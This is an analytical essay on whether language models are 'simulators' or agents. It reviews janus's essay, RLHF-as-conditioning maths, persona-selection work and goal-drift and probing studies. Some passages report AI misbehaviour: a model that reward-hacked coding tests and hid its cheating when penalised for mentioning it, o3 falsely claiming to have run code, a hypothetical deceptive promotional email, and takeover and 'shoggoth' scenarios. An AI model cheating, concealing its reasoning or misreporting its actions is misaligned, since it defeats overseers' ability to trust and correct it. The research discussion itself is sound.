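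The identity is still useful. Suppose a list of sums is equally likely to come from a careful writer, who gets 95% of them right, or a careless one, who gets 50% right. The first answer has a 72.5% chance of being right. If it is wrong, the probability that the writer is careful falls to 9%, and the chance that the next answer is right falls to 54%. An ideal predictor should therefore make more mistakes after seeing one, even if it can do every sum. "It predicts the next token" implies the same thing, but someone who thinks of the model as a student doing its best is unlikely to expect it.

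Shah's example was a rap about the benefits of blood donation that is also careful about evidence. Few people write such raps, and Shah said it was hard to get a base model to combine the two skills. People usually address this with a prompt that makes the text look like the work of someone who has both.

An imperfect network departs from the rule in ways that the word "simulator" doesn't explain. A real list of hashes pairs each hash with its matching input, so the rule predicts that GPT will print matching inputs, but it won't. Shah acknowledged that the rule is literally false for this kind of problem. Habryka objected that language models know more than any living person, so no human process could have produced some of their answers. Shah replied that the rule applied only to base models and agreed that it fails after RLHF.

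Steiner conceded that the simulator frame is no more accurate than thinking directly about next-token prediction. He valued it because it compresses the relevant ideas and helps people write prompts. The frame does conflict with the view that a base model is an agent with fixed aims, since such an agent should show the same aims under very different prompts.

### The value of a name

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who had long experience with language models, was underwhelmed on first reading "Simulators" because it seemed obvious, but later came to value it for naming the idea. Before the essay, nostalgebraist had to rebut separately the claims that GPT was trying to maximise something and that a single answer to a test question showed what it could do. Afterwards, nostalgebraist could respond to either claim by saying that the speaker wasn't thinking of GPT as a simulator.

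Another reviewer was irritated by confident talk of simulacra, objecting that it explains nothing to say GPT-4 made a statement because it was simulating someone who would make it. This complaint is fair when the statement is the only evidence for the character, but weaker when earlier text suggests a character who then helps to predict what follows, as with the careless writer. The reviewer also cited the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". This is evidence against the idea that the model simulates a person who knows the fact, since a person could usually state it either way round, but it isn't evidence against Steiner's claim about the growing text.

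In a review of their own essay, janus wrote that it "mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things" and had been useful for pointing them out and giving people words for them. Janus thought that readers who found controversial claims in it had mostly misunderstood it, but that some might have correctly guessed stronger views that janus holds or seriously entertains. Elsewhere janus wrote that predictors "are (with a sampling loop) simulators". On this account, the network is a predictor and forms a simulator together with the sampling loop, which removes much of the conflict with Yudkowsky.

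### Whose goals are they?

None of these accounts treats a character's goals as the model's goals, but they differ over what else might be inside the network. If the simulation is only the growing text, then the history society's secretary has a goal in the sense that the log keeps moving towards a well-attended meeting. This doesn't show how the network produces the log or whether the network has goals of its own. Shanahan and colleagues need more than this to support their statement that the simulator has no agency at all, such as janus's argument from training together with evidence of inner alignment.

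If Bereska and Gavves are right, a good enough predictor would contain something like the secretary's goals and plans while it writes the log. Those goals would still belong to the secretary, and a new prompt could replace them. But they would be part of the network's computation, where researchers might be able to find them. Bereska and Gavves therefore want alignment research to address characters like the secretary as well as agents that developers create through further training.

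A third possibility, drawn from Yudkowsky's comparison of the predictor to an actress, is that the predictor is more capable than the character and thinks quite differently. Playing a kind secretary or a murderer would then be poor evidence that the predictor itself is kind or murderous. But the comparison can mislead, because an actress has a life and wishes of her own. Yudkowsky's argument that prediction demands great intelligence doesn't establish that a predictor wants anything.

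## Does the distinction hold for models trained by reinforcement learning to act?

Janus's argument that training gives a model no reason to steer relies on the training text existing before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text during training. A program or a person scores each output, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For a coding agent, one output may be a run of several hundred steps in which the model reads files, edits them and runs the code. The score may depend only on whether the tests pass at the end.

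Suppose a developer trained the history society's secretary in this way, with attendance as the reward. In one run the secretary sends a reminder the day before the meeting, and more members come. Training then makes reminders more likely because attendance rose. It would also reinforce an email that falsely promised free wine, if that email raised attendance. Next-token training would make either email more likely only if people in the training text tended to write such emails.

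So the premise fails, and so does janus's main reason for expecting the network to be indifferent to the effects of its output. The network might acquire goals of its own, or it might get better at writing the character of an effective secretary.

### Reinforcement learning as conditioning

In a 2022 comment on "Simulators", janus pointed to a result suggesting that RLHF could leave the simulator intact. The result applies when training includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The best possible policy gives a continuation x the probability

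π(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here π₀(x) is the base model's probability, r(x) is the reward, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Take a prompt with two possible continuations, a polite reply with base probability 0.1 and reward 1, and a rude one with base probability 0.9 and reward 0. If p is the new probability of the polite reply, training maximises

p − β[p ln(p/0.1) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.9)]

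Setting the derivative to zero gives p/(1 − p) = (0.1/0.9) · exp(1/β). The odds of a polite reply start at 1 to 9. At β = 1, they grow by a factor of 2.72, and p rises to 0.23. At β = 0.1, they grow by a factor of about 22,000, and p rises to 0.9996.

This is Bayes' rule, with exp(r/β) as the strength of the evidence. At β = 1, the trained model behaves like the base model after one piece of evidence that the speaker is polite. A prompt could supply similar evidence, so on this account the trained model is a simulator with some context built in.

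Janus did not think the labs were doing this. Anthropic had reported a β of 0.001, which amounts to counting the same evidence a thousand times, and janus thought some training might use no penalty at all. With β that small, a difference of 0.01 in reward multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The labs also stopped training well before it reached the optimum, so the formula doesn't describe the models they got. Janus observed that RLHF models often became almost deterministic, unlike a base model given a natural description of the speaker. Janus thought some form of RLHF might preserve the simulator, but that the methods OpenAI and Anthropic were using did not.

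In November 2022, janus published a post about this loss of variety, which they called mode collapse. Their main example was OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which gave nearly the same answer to an open question every time. Janus first blamed RLHF, then added a correction saying that OpenAI had not trained that model with RLHF. The model's loss of variety was real, but it was poor evidence about reinforcement learning.

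Even exact conditioning would not rule out agency. If a base model had strong evidence that a secretary's work log ends with a full hall, it would write about a secretary who does what is needed to fill it. The formula describes how far a trained model moves from its base, and a small move can be enough to make the model usually write a very purposeful character.

### One character or one agent

In his January 2023 essay, Scott Alexander wrote that "GPT can only simulate". He had previously assumed that ChatGPT was no longer a simulator, and changed his mind partly because of a remark by nostalgebraist. On this view, a model rewarded for good answers and punished for bad ones still simulates, but it simulates a single character, the Helpful, Harmless and Honest Assistant. Alexander didn't find this especially reassuring, because the character can have bad goals. For example, an assistant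 devoted to helping might take over the world to help people who don't want its help.

Martín Soto thinks this only moves the problem. A developer who didn't know how to give an agent the right goal now has to give a character the right goal, and checking whether the character has it is no easier.

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which a creature reduces its prediction errors either by revising its predictions or by acting to make them come true. In 2023 Jan Kulveit argued that language models resemble such creatures but mostly lack the second option, because little of what they write comes back to them as input. He expected this feedback from output to input to grow stronger and make the models more like agents. Reinforcement learning on long tasks provides such feedback during training.

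Kulveit later proposed a three-layer model of trained assistants, with reflex-like responses on the surface, a fairly stable character below them and the prediction machinery at the bottom. A goal could then belong to the character but not to the machinery. But the three-layer model also allows for behaviour that doesn't come from the character.

The 2025 LessWrong post "Case Studies in Simulators and Agents" treats simulators and agents as separate threats and awards points to each for how well it explains published experiments. Simulators got ten points for an experiment in which a model trained on examples of insecure code began praising Hitler. According to the post, the examples suggested the sort of character who would write insecure code, and such characters misbehave in other ways too. Agents got ten points for an experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks through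 reinforcement learning. When the experimenters cut the reward for written reasoning that mentioned cheating, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

The second experiment's result is what we would expect given the failed premise, since training rewarded the concealment for its effect on the score. The points are matters of judgement, and the post describes its choice of experiments as arbitrary.

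In the discussion of the post, its defenders suggested a test for telling a simulator from an agent: a simulator should produce many characters with independent goals, while an agent should have a single coherent goal. A reader had replied that after heavy reinforcement learning it may be hard to distinguish an agentic model from an agentic character. This is a serious difficulty for the test, because if only one character ever appears after training, both accounts predict the same goal under every prompt. Another reader expected that a little reinforcement learning would favour some characters over others, and that a lot would either fuse parts of them into an agent or let one character absorb the rest.

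### Agency outside the character

Anthropic researchers have since developed a view close to Alexander's. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. It credits janus, among others, for the idea. It leaves open whether all of an AI assistant's agency belongs to the Assistant.

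What they call the operating system view is at one extreme. It holds that the network only runs the simulation and every goal belongs to a character. The "shoggoth" view, named after a tentacled monster, is at the other extreme. It holds that the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. They also describe an intermediate case, a router that switches between characters. If a company trained a model to keep users talking, the network might learn to try different characters until one held the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters had that goal.

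Marks and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows preferences outside the Assistant's turns. They gave it a message in which a user flips a coin to choose the model's next task, cut off just before the result. Heads meant a probability problem, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference appeared across 50 versions of the test, including ones that swapped the two sides of the coin, while the base model gave each side a probability of about 50%.

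The prompt expressed no preference between the tasks, so this one must come from the weights, as a result of training after the base-model stage. It also affected the user's words, which the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. This is good evidence against the view that the trained model only predicts text, although a bias in one word does not amount to a plan. The bias also has more than one possible explanation. The network may have preferences of its own, the Assistant's traits may have leaked into everything the network writes, or the network may have learned to expect stories that go the way the Assistant would like.

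Another observation supports the operating system view. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file. Marks and colleagues see few signs of coherent goals in such text, which is evidence against the strong shoggoth view. It is weaker evidence against a network that has goals but could not advance them through that file.

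Marks and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning can create agency without characters, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go from random weights. They expect training to reuse a language model's existing characters where it can, because that is easier than building an agent from nothing, but they think much more reinforcement learning could weaken this tendency. Developers greatly expanded such training in 2025, and Marks and colleagues' impression, for which they give no measurement, is that the Assistant did not become a worse guide to behaviour afterwards. They also judge the idea that further training is just conditioning "somewhat too strong" for the evidence, which agrees with janus's caveat of 2022.

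### Goals in the prompt and goals in the log

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures how firmly agents hold the goals people give them. It defines goal-directedness as the share of its relevant ability that a model uses. This is calculated as the model's score minus the score of random actions, divided by the same difference for an agent that made full use of the model's abilities. For example, if random stacking gave a tower of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities gave 18 cm, and the model's own attempt gave 17 cm, its goal-directedness would be two thirds.

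Everitt and colleagues estimated the models' abilities from separate subtasks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors of about 10%. When estimating a block's height was the whole task, models could do it well by measuring repeatedly. When the estimate was only a step towards building something, every model took fewer measurements, and most built worse towers as a result. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests a stable property of each model. But the researchers tested only goals stated in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early might lack commitment to the goal, or it might be following a habit from training, such as keeping its outputs short. They also left out reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning before answering, because these kept inventing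 the environment's replies.

A firmer test is to give an agent a goal and then pressure it to pursue a different one. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), models managed a simulated investment fund, with instructions in the system prompt to maximise profits. Emails and news reports then pushed them towards companies with low emissions, without ordering them to change the goal. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget invested in line with the goal, compared with a run without pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. With a plain statement of the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them to ignore emissions completely greatly reduced the drift, and the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

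Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with newer models and an explicit prompt. Apart from minor fluctuations, only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps. They then gave the newer models a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten steps, with the stated goal unchanged. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, now did. Some of the other models identified the right goal but failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

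They also ran a test much like reversing the secretary's goal line halfway through a log. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the experimenters rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although Claude usually switched when it could reason first.

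The log, which recorded 15 steps of profit-seeking, is a simpler explanation for the continued pursuit of profit than a goal in the weights. The emails in the second phase also argued for profit. The transcript experiment is easier to interpret because the same model with the same goal line behaved differently when given a different history. For those models, the log helped set the goal. The models that recovered are harder to classify. They may hold a goal as an agent does, or they may have learned to give the system prompt much more weight than the rest of the text.

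### Looking for the goal inside the network

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a goal inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had to move one square at a time through a grid of walls and open squares to a marked goal. They trained small separate networks, called probes, to read the map from the model's internal activity. Even on grids of 15 by 15 squares, the probes placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average.

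Another probe, used to predict the model's moves, identified the next one 66% of the time from activity after the model had reasoned, against 25% for guessing. From activity before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, against 0.1% for guessing. On average, 58% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the imprecise grid decoded from its activity.

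So the network's computation contains something like a goal and a rough plan. This is consistent with the model being an agent, but we would also expect it under Bereska and Gavves's simulator hypothesis, and the goal came from the prompt. Arghal and colleagues also had trouble showing that the model uses what the probes read. When they altered the internal activity directly, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, and only at certain tokens.

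When the grid contained a key but no door for it to open, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from its training text that keys matter in games. If so, the model had a small aim in its weights that competed with the one in the prompt. A base model imitating game players might do the same, so an aim in the weights need not come from reinforcement learning.

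### How far agents now get

The nonprofit METR measures an AI model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

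If the chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every hour's worth of work, a system with a 12-hour horizon would get through each hour 94% of the time, and one with a 40-hour horizon 98%. But Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

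Of the four things that *Cyborgism* said GPT lacked, long-term coherence has therefore improved enormously, at least on tasks like these. Menon and colleagues' first test suggests that goal-directedness has improved too, but their transcript test shows that robustness still depends on the model and on what is already in its context. Grounding is harder to judge, because tools give models real information, but Marks and colleagues cite cases in which OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on its own MacBook.

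The gains are also uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the results useful. Agents have improved most on tasks where training can score the results of their actions, which is evidence that the training produces effective action. But an agent's time horizon would be the same whether the goal belonged to the network, a character or the prompt.

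Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that language-model agents have trouble meeting any standard definition of an agent. The underlying model keeps no memory between calls, its outputs vary by chance, small changes of wording can alter its behaviour, and it deals with the world only through text. It is therefore hard to say where the agent begins and ends, or whether it is the same agent an hour later. A scaffold's memory helps, but Perrier and Bennett think that what persists then depends on who edits that memory.

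This argument would look wrong today if it had claimed that these systems can't do sustained work. Arghal and colleagues have also now decoded plans from a model's internal activity, which seems to weaken Perrier and Bennett's statement that nobody can reliably identify agentic behaviour there. Perrier and Bennett's point about identity has held up better. When Qwen3-235B took over GPT-4o-mini's transcript, it moved the fund further towards low-emission companies. Its instructions ruled out that aim, and it had not adopted it when working alone, so the aim passed from one model to the other through the transcript.
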